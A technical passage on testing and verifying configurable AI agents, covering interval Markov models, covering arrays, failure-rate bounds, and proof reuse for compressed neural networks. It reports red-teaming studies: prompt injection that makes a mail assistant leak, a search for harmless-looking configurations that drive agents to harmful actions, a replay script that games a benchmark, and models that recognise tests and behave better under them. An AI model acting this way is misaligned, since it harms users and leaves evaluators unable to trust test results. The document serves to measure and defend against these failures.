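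Statistical tests can detect some cases where a Markov chain's state leaves out history that matters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state. This comparison detected the problem in all 15 sets of artificial runs in which the previous state mattered, while a test based only on how long successful runs took detected it in none. All of the paper's validation used artificial runs, so it doesn't show how often real agents behave like Markov chains.

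Attackers choose their messages to succeed, so the analyst can model that choice as an action in the decision process, with one action for each tested class of hostile message. The highest failure probability then covers an attacker who always picks the most effective of these classes, but not one who uses a class that nobody has tested.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range. As *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains, the analysis then covers every set of probabilities within the ranges that adds up to 1, including the worst case. Suppose tests of the mail assistant show that the filter lets through between 5% and 15% of harmful sends, and give the following ranges for the models:

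| Model | Attempts, and leaks without the filter | Leaks with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.001 to 0.004: passes | 0.00005 to 0.0006: passes |
| M2 | 0.007 to 0.014: fails | 0.00035 to 0.0021: passes |
| M3 | 0.04 to 0.06: fails | 0.002 to 0.009: undecided |

Five of the six decisions stay the same. M3 with the filter, which passed exactly at the limit before, is now undecided. There is nothing left to split, so the analyst needs more test runs or a better filter.

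Only the upper end of a range matters for accepting a limit on leaks, but other properties can depend on whether the lower end is zero. For example, if the chance of a reply is at least 0.01 at every step, a customer will eventually get one with probability 1, whereas the reply may never come if the range starts at zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the standard methods for decision processes carry over directly when every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. A range for an event that never occurred in the tests usually meets neither condition.

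Ranges can also be too pessimistic, because the analysis treats each one separately. Suppose a model follows whatever it reads with an unknown probability x between 0.2 and 0.8, and a leak requires it to follow a hostile instruction and then ignore a warning. The true probability of a leak is x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25. Separate ranges allow both steps to have probability 0.8, which gives a worst case of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) keep such shared quantities as parameters in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* and obtain substantially tighter estimates, although the resulting models are harder to solve.

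The ranges account for the limited number of test runs, but only if later tasks resemble the tested ones. If an attacker finds a message that M1 obeys in 30% of tasks, the range of 0.001 to 0.004 no longer applies, and neither does any bound calculated from it.

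## Testing a sample of configurations

Sixty of the mail assistant's 240 configurations permit an unapproved transfer, and only running the real system can show how often the model misuses that permission. Testing is also the only way to check properties that concern meaning, such as a ban on false promises of a refund, which need testing in all 240 configurations.

Running a system hundreds of times in each of 240 configurations is expensive but feasible. Doing the same for millions of configurations is not feasible, so the analyst has to choose a sample. The conclusions that a clean result supports then depend on how the analyst chose the configurations and how many runs each one received.

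### Covering arrays

A good sample for catching interactions between options includes as many combinations of their settings as possible. A covering array of strength t is a list of valid configurations in which every valid combination of any t option settings occurs at least once. This is called t-wise coverage, or pairwise coverage when t = 2. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. A constraint leaves 34 of the 36 combinations valid, and nine of those 34 are enough to cover every valid pair of settings.

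A small sample is enough because each configuration covers many pairs. The mail assistant has seven settings (model, prompt, S, W, C, D and A), so each configuration contains 21 pairs, and the whole family has 120 valid pairs. A pairwise sample needs at least 3 × 4 = 12 configurations, because each configuration contains only one of the twelve pairs of model and prompt. Twelve are also enough. Each cell in this table is one configuration and lists the options that are on.

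| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | C, D, A | S | W | S, W, C, D, A |
| M2 | S, W, A | W, C | S, C, D, A | A |
| M3 | none | S, W, D, A | S, A | W |

Every valid pair of settings appears in the table. For example, C on with A off occurs in M2 with P2. But no cell has both S and W without A. The leak through a malicious web page, described earlier, needs that combination, so the sample misses it. That leak is possible in 20 configurations, including the travel agency's copy.

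Three-wise coverage would catch that leak. The three largest settings have 3, 4 and 2 values, so the sample needs at least 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations, but the rule that D requires A raises this minimum. Each of the twelve pairs of model and prompt needs one configuration with D on and another with A off, which makes 24. None of these has A on and D off, and that combination must occur with each of the four prompts, so the sample needs at least 28 configurations.

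Using what the model checker has already established takes less testing. Eight of the twelve configurations in the table can't leak, so for this property the analyst should build the array from the 60 configurations that can. A is off in all 60, so "S and W without A" becomes an ordinary pair, S and W. Any pairwise sample of the 60 includes that pair, and twelve configurations are still enough for such a sample.

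Covering arrays grow slowly with the number of options. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the known formula for k on/off options without constraints. The smallest pairwise sample has N configurations, where N is the smallest number for which

k ≤ (N − 1)! / (⌈N/2⌉! · (N − 1 − ⌈N/2⌉)!)

When every option is either on or off, a formula gives the smallest number of configurations that cover every pair of settings. Ten options need six configurations, and 126 options need ten. If some pairs are forbidden, there is no such formula, and finding the smallest sample becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

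### Proving that a sample is as small as possible

For a long time, sampling tools could produce a covering array but could not determine how much larger it was than the smallest one. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) solved this for many systems in *How Low Can We Go?* with a program that has two parts, which run at the same time. One part repeatedly removes some configurations from a sample and looks for the fewest that restore full coverage. The other collects combinations, no two of which can appear in the same valid configuration. Each of these combinations needs its own configuration, so their number is a lower bound on the size of any sample with full coverage. The arguments for 12 and 28 above work the same way. If the sample's size equals the bound, the sample is provably the smallest possible.

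In tests on 47 systems with between 9 and 1,408 options, the program found smaller pairwise samples than any earlier tool for 85% of the systems in 15-minute runs, and the samples were 22% smaller on average. In longer runs, it proved that its sample was the smallest possible for 63% of the systems. For one of them, an email program with ten options, the smallest pairwise sample has six configurations.

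Their results also show that the number of options poorly predicts sample size. A version of the BusyBox command-line tools with 1,018 options needs at most 22 configurations, while EMBToolkit, with 1,179 options, needs 1,872 because its constraints prevent many combinations from sharing a configuration. In *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling*, Fekete, Keldenich and colleagues (2025) later presented a program that handles only pairs. It found provably smallest samples for 85% of the systems in a benchmark collection, within an hour each, including some with about 500 million valid pairs.

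Dropping one configuration from a sample may save a few minutes when testing conventional software, but it saves 299 runs when testing an AI agent that needs that many per configuration.

### How many options a fault involves

A t-wise sample that reveals no faults is reassuring only if few faults require a combination of more than t settings. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked this against thousands of failure reports. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all, or nearly all, of the failures involved no more than six interacting variables. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which pairwise testing could have detected over 70% of faults and three-wise testing about 90%.

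Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concluded from such data, in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, that if every fault in a system is triggered by some combination of n or fewer parameters, then testing all combinations of n parameters is effectively as good as testing everything. With n = 6, the mail assistant would still need tests on at least 120 of its 240 configurations, but a family with fifty options would need tests on only a tiny fraction of its configurations.

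For a new system, it is hard to establish the maximum number of settings that must combine to cause a failure. A NIST page summarises six early studies, which found maxima between four and six, and calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Failure reports also include only the failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs eight settings together is less likely to occur in use. Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to variables with a small set of discrete values, which excludes a system prompt that an operator can write freely.

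With language models, one run of each configuration isn't enough. If M3 with P4 leaks in 10% of runs, a single run will probably miss it. Detecting a 10% failure rate with 95% probability takes 29 runs per configuration, or 348 for the twelve in the sample. A 1% rate takes 299 per configuration, or 3,588 in total.

### Random, risk-weighted and adversarial samples

A uniform random sample gives every valid configuration the same chance of selection but does not guarantee that any particular combination appears. A random sample of twelve from the mail assistant's 240 configurations would miss M3 with P4 about 53% of the time. It would include at least one of the 20 configurations with S and W but not A about 66% of the time, while the pairwise table includes none. Random sampling can also limit the estimated share of faulty configurations in the whole family. If tests reliably reveal whether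 a configuration is faulty, finding no fault in 59 randomly chosen configurations gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of the family is faulty, no matter how large the family is.

The sample must be drawn uniformly from the valid configurations, and it is easy to get this wrong. Suppose a program includes D with probability one half and then sets A to whatever the rules allow. About half of its sample will have D, although only a third of the 240 valid configurations do. For a small family, the analyst can avoid this by numbering the valid configurations and drawing numbers uniformly at random.

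Risk-weighted selection puts more tests where a failure would be likelier or do more damage, such as configurations that combine web access with sending, or those that handle medical mail. If the analyst picks them by hand, the result applies only to the configurations tested. If a program draws configuration i with a known probability qᵢ, the analyst can still estimate the average failure rate over all N configurations from m runs:

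estimate = (1/m) · Σ yᵢ / (N · qᵢ), summed over the runs

where yᵢ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the vendor draws each of the 20 configurations with S and W twice as often as each of the other 40 that can leak. A failure in one of the 20 then counts as two thirds of a failure, and a failure in one of the 40 as four thirds.

Adversarial selection uses the result of each test to choose the next one, in order to find a failure. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with four-wise and random selection in tests of language model applications, including a navigation assistant from BMW. The study divided user requests into features such as politeness, slang, topic and spelling mistakes, and used an evolutionary algorithm to recombine the requests that came closest to causing a failure. Adversarially selected tests had a failure rate 2.2 times that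 of the best alternative on safety questions and 2.5 times on navigation. Four-wise and random selection performed about equally.

The experiment varied what users wrote and kept each system's configuration fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about how to choose configurations. But it suggests that covering combinations helps less when failures depend on how a model reacts to wording than when they come from a specific clash in the code. A guided search also tends to keep finding variations on a failure it has already found. On DeepSeek-V3, the guided search found examples from 79% of the groups of similar failures, while random selection found examples from 89%.

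| Selection | What a clean result supports | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| t-wise | No fault appears every time some t settings come together | Faults that need more settings, and failures that occur only in some runs |
| Uniform random | Few configurations are faulty, or the average failure rate is low | A small number of very bad configurations |
| Risk-weighted | The configurations judged most dangerous passed | Configurations wrongly judged harmless |
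| Adversarial | A particular search, with a particular budget, found nothing | Whatever the search didn't think of trying |

An analyst can combine these methods. For the mail assistant, it would make sense to start with a pairwise sample of the 60 configurations, add the ones the largest customers use, and devote the rest of the budget to a search.

### How many runs each configuration needs

If a configuration fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the analyst can claim with confidence 1 − α that

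p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

and to establish a limit p₀ the number of clean runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀)

For 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the analyst needs 299 runs. The more familiar formula for a margin of error, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), doesn't work when no run fails, because p̂ and the margin are then both zero, which would wrongly imply that the system never fails.

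Suppose the vendor wants to publish a list of those of the 60 configurations that leak in at most 1% of runs. With 299 runs each, a configuration with a true rate just above 1% still has almost a 5% chance of passing. If all 60 were that bad, at least one would probably end up on the list, with a probability of about 95%. To be 95% confident that the whole list is correct, the analyst can divide α by the number of configurations, which is the Bonferroni correction:

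n ≥ ln(0.05 / 60) / ln(0.99) = 705.5

Each configuration then needs 706 clean runs, for a total of 42,360. The number of runs per configuration grows only logarithmically with the number of configurations, so the total is large mainly because there are 60 configurations to test.

The one exception is when the vendor will only ever claim that all 60 are within the limit, and will give up the whole claim after a single failure. Then 299 runs each are enough, or 17,940 in total. If the claim is wrong, at least one configuration exceeds 1%, and that configuration has less than a 5% chance of passing, regardless of the others. But the vendor will usually have to give up the claim. Even if every configuration leaked only once in 10,000 runs, the 17,940 runs would contain a failure about 83% of the time.

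A vendor who expects an occasional failure should allow for it in advance. With f permitted failures, n has to be large enough that

Σ n! / (i! (n − i)!) · p₀ⁱ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed over i = 0 to f

Testing one configuration against a 1% limit on its failure rate, with one failure permitted, takes 473 runs. The analyst has to fix the number of permitted failures, f, and the number of runs, n, before testing. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees a failure at run 200 and then extends the test to 473 has given the configuration two chances to pass, so the stated confidence is too high.

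If the vendor can do only 299 runs, it could pick one of the 60 configurations at random for each run. If all 299 are clean, the vendor can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over the 60 is at most 1%. But the average would be 1% if 59 configurations never failed and one failed 60% of the time. Giving each configuration five runs is slightly better, but five clean runs can't rule out a 45% failure rate, so neither result gives much assurance to a customer with a bad configuration.

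### Searching for ordinary configurations that cause harm

When operators can write their own prompts and notes, testers cannot list every configuration, so an adversarial search becomes more attractive. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for configurations that look ordinary but lead an agent to do something harmful that nobody asked for. They studied personal assistants modelled on OpenClaw, which are configured through text files covering the agent's character, user, memory and regular tasks. Users can also install skills, which are files with instructions on when and how to use an outside service.

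For each skill, a language model proposed several harmful target actions. The search for one target action works as follows:

1. Start from a freshly installed agent with the skill and a harmless task.
2. Pick a configuration from those tried so far, usually one that came close to causing the target action.
3. Have a language model propose five realistic changes, each to a single file. It may not ask for the target action or use manipulative tricks such as hidden instructions.
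4. Run each changed agent with simulated tools, and have a judge model decide whether the agent carried out the action and how safe the run was.
5. Stop if the action occurred in a run that the judge rated as unsafe. Otherwise, save the results and repeat from step 2, up to 25 times.

Nöther and colleagues applied this to the 473 most downloaded skills in a public collection, with 1,590 target actions. For 39.2% of the target actions, the search found a configuration that led to the action, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one such configuration. On average, the search took eight rounds and changed two or three files. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as looking harmless, so someone who only read the files would probably have approved them.

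On a subset of 100 skills, directly telling the agent to perform the harmful action worked for 1.3% of the actions, planting instructions in the tools' output worked for 7.8%, and the search worked for 38.2%. Agents often recognised and refused the direct request or the planted instruction, but an ordinary-looking configuration contained no obviously harmful instruction to refuse. In many of the harmful runs, the agent interpreted vague instructions in an extreme way. About two thirds of the successful configurations changed the file of regular tasks. The agent carries out these tasks without a user present and was reluctant to interrupt them with questions.

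The judge's labels matched human labels in 98.5% of 200 runs, half of which it had marked as harmful, so judging errors can account for only a small part of the 39.2%. The simulated tools are a bigger source of uncertainty. Some were short programs and others were language models that generated plausible output from the skill's description, so a real service might have returned an error or required confirmation where the simulation let the action proceed. The main experiment also used one mid-sized open model, Gemma 4 31B, as both the agent and its judge. In a smaller test, four other open models gave rates between 32.5% and 75.3%.

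These percentages don't measure how often users get hurt. The search stopped at the first success and ran each configuration only once, so a success shows that the action can happen but not how often. The search was also designed to move towards dangerous configurations, so 39.2% is not the share of all configurations that are dangerous. For the actions it failed to cause, at most 125 hand-picked configurations passed, which provides no statistical bound on the other configurations.

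An operator would naturally follow such a search by running each configuration it found a few hundred times with realistic tools. If a configuration fails in 30% of those runs, the harness needs a change, such as an approval step for regular tasks. If the failure never recurs, it may have been an oddity of the simulation.

### Sampling the situations as well

The formulas for clean runs assume that the runs are independent draws from the situations the system will face. Repeating a few test cases many times breaks that assumption. Suppose 10% of hostile messages always make the mail assistant leak, and a tester writes ten messages and runs each 30 times. There is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that all ten messages are harmless, in which case the tester will see 300 clean runs from a system that fails on a tenth of hostile messages. A tester who needs 299 independent runs should therefore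 use a different message for each one.

A system can also pass a fixed set of test cases by repeating memorized actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's clicks and keystrokes on OSWorld, a popular benchmark, and wrote a script that replays them regardless of what is on the screen. The script completed 71.1% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. They then built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone apps in which the stored data, visual design and starting screen vary independently, giving over 3.2 million test situations. On DigiWorld, the model completed 45.7% of the tasks and the script 6.9%.

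These experiments measured success at tasks, but safety tests have the same weakness. A developer who trains a model on the published attack messages can make it pass the test without making it resist new attacks. DigiWorld also uses a program to check that each task is possible, fits the stored data and isn't already complete at the start. A safety test can use a similar check to confirm that the harmful action is possible. If the tester forgets to connect S, or the mailbox contains nothing confidential, the assistant will pass every time.

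Test designers now combine risks and situations systematically. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) build each test from a risk, an attack method and an environment such as email or payments. For every pair of risk and method, they sample ten environments and discard those where the harm couldn't occur. After each run, code checks the files, records and tool calls. In tests of four widely used agent programs, attacks through both the user's messages and the tools' output succeeded 93.9% of the time on average.

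In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) also varied the configuration. They generated 1,072 scenarios, selected to cover 16 kinds of risk and a range of subject areas, and ran each on 12 models under two system prompts. One prompt told the agent that it was trusted to work independently, and the other warned it about the risks of its own actions. Across the 24 combinations, 47.1% of runs were unsafe, and most risk categories had fewer unsafe runs under the warning. Every combination faced the same scenarios, so differences between combinations don't come from some having easier tests.

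### Auditing what the tests cover

A coverage audit checks what a set of tests leaves out. For options, this means counting the combinations the tests cover. The vendor's original test of the law firm's copy covered 21 of the mail assistant's 120 valid pairs, or 17.5%. Adding the travel agency's copy would have raised this to 36 pairs, or 30%. Qin and colleagues compared measures of this kind on 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that the share of covered combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a set detects.

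Nobody can count unsafe behaviours in the same way, because there is no complete list of them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measure the coverage of tool-call tests indirectly. For each test case in a benchmark, a language model writes a short safety rule that would prevent the failure. They reduce these rules to a compact set that makes the agent pass the whole benchmark. Another model then lists possible sequences of tool calls, works out how each could go wrong, and turns them into new test cases. If the agent still behaves unsafely in a new case with all the rules in its system prompt, they count that case as not covered by the benchmark.

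An audit of three benchmarks in twelve settings reported that more than 20% of unsafe behaviours were still not covered. In one example, an agent replied to the right email but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. A mail assistant's vendor could easily overlook this case because every call goes to an approved recipient and only the content is wrong.

The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. With rules from the same benchmark, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. An agent that is bad at following rules will keep failing even when the benchmark covered the problem, so the rate for a strong model is a better estimate of the benchmark's gaps. The rate also levelled off as the number of new cases grew. This may mean only that the model writing the cases had stopped producing new kinds of cases, and Chen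 and colleagues don't claim that their audit is complete.

### Models that recognise a test

All of the bounds assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A model may notice that it is in a test, for instance because the addresses look invented or the simulated tools contradict each other, and then behave more carefully. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test runs and never fails in those, but otherwise fails at its real rate p. The tests then measure (1 − r) · p, and 299 clean runs show only that

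p ≤ 0.01 / (1 − r)

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, the limit of 1% becomes 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no limit, however many are run. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to a real person.

Testers can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by using the production harness and prompt, copying real mailboxes with their owners' consent, and intercepting a message only after the model has received the usual confirmation. They can also compare test runs with logs from normal use. If the assistant calls S in 30% of ordinary tasks in production but in only 10% of similar tasks in tests, something about the tests is changing its behaviour. A close match is weaker evidence that the tests don't affect behaviour, since the model might behave differently only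 in the rare hostile cases that matter.

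## Reusing proofs between variants of a neural network

Tests of a model cover only the inputs tried, and every compressed or retrained copy needs its own tests. For a small neural network, an analyst can instead prove a property for every input in a region, then reuse part of that proof for copies with slightly different weights. M1 is far too large for this, but the mail assistant may also contain small networks, such as a filter that selects which outgoing messages to hold. The vendor may ship that filter at several levels of numerical precision.

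### What a proof about a network covers

Let f be the network, X a region of inputs and Y the set of allowed outputs. A verifier tries to prove

for every x in X: f(x) is in Y

The region usually contains infinitely many inputs. For example, it might be all the images an attacker can make by changing four neighbouring pixels of a photograph, and Y might be the outputs that still give the correct label. Researchers call this kind of property local robustness.

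A toy version of the mail filter has one input x, a number that the harness calculates from the message. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = 1.3 − h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The filter holds a message if y is positive, and the vendor wants to prove that it holds every message with x between −1 and 1.

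Bound propagation works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1.3 − 2 = −0.7 and 1.3. The lower bound is negative, so this doesn't prove the property. The calculation allows both hidden neurons to equal 1 at once, which can't happen because x would have to be both 1 and −1.

Branching removes the impossible combination. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.3. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at least 0.3. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds with a margin of 0.3. The proof took three bound calculations, one that failed and two that succeeded.

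In a larger network, a verifier may have to branch on many neurons. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so n such neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Good tools reduce this number with tighter bounds. For example, α,β-CROWN uses linear functions as bounds instead of fixed numbers, and branches only where these bounds are too loose. It won the competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

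### Templates for intermediate results

Verifying a single image can involve hundreds of regions. A patch of two by two pixels has 729 possible positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and each position defines a region that needs its own proof. These regions all start from the same image, so they often produce similar values in the later layers.

A template is a box of values at an intermediate layer that the verifier has already proved safe. In the toy filter, if h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.6, then y is at least 0.1. If the next region to check has x between −0.5 and 0.2, then h₁ is at most 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.5. These values fit inside the box, so the verifier can stop at that layer. It skips only one layer in the toy filter but can skip four or five in a seven-layer network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*,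 credit Fischer and colleagues with introducing the method, which cut the computation needed to verify a single network by a factor of up to 2.9.

Moving a template to a compressed copy takes an extra step, because the layers after the template may also have changed. If a copy of the filter has output weights of −1.1 instead of −1, the same box gives a lower bound of 1.3 − 1.32 = −0.02, and the template is no longer valid. Shrinking the box to 0.55 raises the bound to 0.09. The verifier needs to make this correction only once per copy and can then use the template for all the regions.

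Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, built this into a tool called FANC. They tested it on copies of four networks that recognise handwritten digits or classify small colour photographs. Some copies stored their weights in 16 or 8 bits, and others had lost up to 90% of their weights through pruning, which deletes the smallest ones. FANC can prove everything the ordinary verifier can, because it falls back on that verifier whenever no template fits.

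The savings depend on how similar the copy is to the original. For one digit network, FANC was about 2.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch with up to 60% of the weights pruned, but only 1.09 times as fast at 70% and slightly slower at 80%. For one of the photograph networks, it was about 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast on 16-bit copies and saved almost no time on the 8-bit copy. These figures exclude the time spent making the templates. With that time included, verifying an original and one quantized copy was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as verifying both from scratch.

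### Reusing the branching tree

A verifier that branches produces a tree of cases, and a slightly changed network often needs the same tree. Suppose a copy of the filter has hidden weights of 1.1 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −1:

h₁′ = max(0, 1.1x)
h₂′ = max(0, −0.9x)
y′ = 1.3 − h₁′ − h₂′

The verifier can skip the calculation that failed before and start with the two cases, so it needs two bound calculations instead of three. When x ≥ 0, y′ is at least 0.2, and when x ≤ 0, y′ is at least 0.4.

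Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, developed this approach in a tool called IVAN. IVAN also removes branches that had barely improved the bounds and tries the most productive ones first. In their small worked example, starting from scratch takes nine bound calculations, reusing the tree takes five, and using the shortened tree takes three.

Unlike FANC, IVAN works with complete verification, which eventually either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. The table compares both tools against the same verifiers run from scratch.

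| Tool | Networks | Property | Copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | Four image classifiers, 1,400 to 8,960 neurons | The label survives changes to a few pixels, rotation or brightening | 16-bit and 8-bit | Median 1.55, at most 4.1 |
| FANC | The same four | The label survives changes to a small patch | 10% to 90% pruned | Median 1.48, at most 2.8 |
| IVAN | Five image classifiers, 512 to 9,508 neurons | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 16-bit and 8-bit | Mean 2.4, at most 43 |
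| IVAN | The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 300 neurons each | The engineers' rules for advice to the pilot | 16-bit and 8-bit | Mean 3.8 |

The factor of 43 comes from one hard problem, for which IVAN cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On easy problems, IVAN was often slightly slower than starting from scratch, but these took little time anyway. As with FANC, 8-bit copies of the image classifiers gained less than 16-bit copies. When the researchers changed every weight at random by up to 10%, verification took longer with the old tree than without it for four of the five image classifiers.

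Neither study included 4-bit copies, the kind whose refusals changed most in the tests of small chat models. *MUC-G4* (2025), a later method that reuses the logical core of a proof, also worked better on quantized copies than on pruned ones, because quantization switched fewer neurons on or off.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification calculates how far apart the outputs of two networks can be, without first bounding each network separately. Separate bounds give a very loose limit on the difference. Without branching, the bounds on y and y′ are both −0.7 to 1.3, which shows only that the outputs differ by at most 2.

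The better way is to pair each neuron with its counterpart and follow the difference through the layers. Before the ReLU, the two versions of the first hidden neuron differ by 1.1x − x = 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so h₁ and h₁′ also differ by at most 0.1. The same holds for h₂ and h₂′, so the outputs differ by at most 0.2.

The original has a proved margin of 0.3, so y′ is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the copy keeps the property. This bound is cautious, since the copy's real margin is 0.2. But the analyst can apply the same difference bound of 0.2 to any other property of the filter over the same region with a proved margin above 0.2.

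It matters which quantity the bound covers. Many classifiers have a separate score for each label, and the margin is the gap between the two highest. If each score can change by 0.2, the gap can shrink by 0.4, so a margin of 0.3 is not enough.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced the method in *ReluDiff* (2020). The follow-up, *NeuroDiff* (2020), gives an example on a small network. Analyzing the two versions separately bounds the difference in their outputs between −21.83 and 21.12, while analyzing them together narrows the range to between −3.11 and 2.56. The method needs two networks with the same number of layers and similar weights, so it suits a quantized copy but would not help much in comparing M1 with M2, even if they were small enough to analyze.

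Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, examined which comparisons between two networks benefit from tracking the difference between them. Their tool was typically more than ten times faster than earlier ones at verifying that the outputs differ by at most a fixed amount ε. Tracking the difference didn't help to verify that both networks always choose the same label, and they argue that no refinement of the method would change this. When two labels are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change the choice, so the verifier has to locate the ties.

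They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the copy to agree with the original only where the original is confident. Their tool could prove this in over four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. This isn't comparable with the speed-ups reported for FANC and IVAN, because it is a specialised tool's advantage over a general one, whereas theirs measure how much reuse speeds up a given verifier.

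### Why sharing stops helping

Das and colleagues investigated when templates save time. In their model, if every layer takes equally long, templates at layer k of a network with L layers save this share of the work:

ρ · (L − k) / L

where ρ is the share of regions that fit a template. With seven layers, templates at the third layer and a match rate of 80%, the saving is 0.8 × 4/7, or about 46%. That makes verification at most 1.8 times faster, before subtracting the time for making and checking templates. Match rates are usually higher in later layers, but then fewer layers remain to skip.

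The match rate depends largely on which neurons are stable. A neuron is stable in a region if its input is never negative or never positive there, so ReLU is linear over that region. A template that covers two regions has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in either. If hundreds of regions each have different unstable neurons, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that the verifier can't prove the property for it. Das and colleagues measured the share of neurons that are "jointly stable", meaning stable across most regions. Templates rarely matched when this share was low, and sometimes failed to match even when it was high, because the ranges of values could still differ too much.

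Match rates depended heavily on training. Networks trained for provable robustness usually had higher rates than others, and a photograph classifier with ordinary training had no matching regions in the main experiment.

That experiment covered 48 combinations of network, verification method and way of generating regions, with 750,000 regions for each network. The earlier practice of always placing one template at the second and third layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster in some cases but up to 14% slower in others. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries 200 regions per image, then chooses how many templates to use, if any, and at which layers. It was faster than the fixed practice in 46 of the 48 combinations, by a factor of 1.13 on average. Where templates didn't help, it slowed verification by only 1.6% on average.

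Even when sharing proofs works well, each copy of the network still needs its own verification run. For a digit network and nine pruned copies, FANC reduced the total time per image from 298 seconds to 171. The family-based search on the harness saves far more, because it handles behaviour once for all the configurations that share it. But compressing a network usually changes weights in every layer, so two copies may have no calculation exactly in common.

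### How large the networks are

The image classifiers in these reuse experiments have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Verifiers without reuse have attempted much larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, and the largest network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and other trained numbers). The list also includes much smaller networks, such as ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters, and a sentence classifier with 4,000.

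Of the networks in the competition, vision transformers are the most similar to language models, because they also use attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the input affect how the network processes the others. One set of problems uses two vision transformers that classify photographs, with only about 60% accuracy. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Another set, of networks that generate and check road images, also includes vision transformers. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input.

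Gemma 4 31B, the mid-sized open model in the search for harmful agent configurations, has about 31 billion parameters, roughly 225 times as many as VGG16 and 400,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformer classifiers.

The competition lists the problems people posed, whether or not the tools solved them. Parameter counts also don't measure difficulty well. Some VGG16 problems let the attacker change a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A proof for a single-pixel problem covers a tiny part of the inputs the network can receive.

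Language models add a further difficulty because they generate a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. A proof about a 500-token reply therefore has to cover 500 passes through the network and all the ways the early tokens could have differed.

### A faster verifier would still need a specification

If a future verifier could handle M1, an analyst could ask it to prove that no reply contains a sixteen-digit number. The only barrier to that proof is the size of the network, which better algorithms or hardware might eventually overcome. Neither would make it possible to prove that no reply misleads a customer, because "misleads" has no exact definition.

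Comparing two variants partly avoids the problem of specification. Teuber and colleagues point out that equivalence is relatively easy to formalise because the original network serves as the reference. If a verifier could prove that M1 and its compressed copy behave almost identically, the failure rates measured for M1 would carry over to the copy, and nobody would have to define "misleading" in a formula.

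The proof would have to be extremely tight, however. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If no score differs by more than ε between the two variants, then at the standard temperature of 1 the probability of any token differs by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Over n tokens, the factors multiply, so the failure rates satisfy

p_copy ≤ e^(2εn) · p_original

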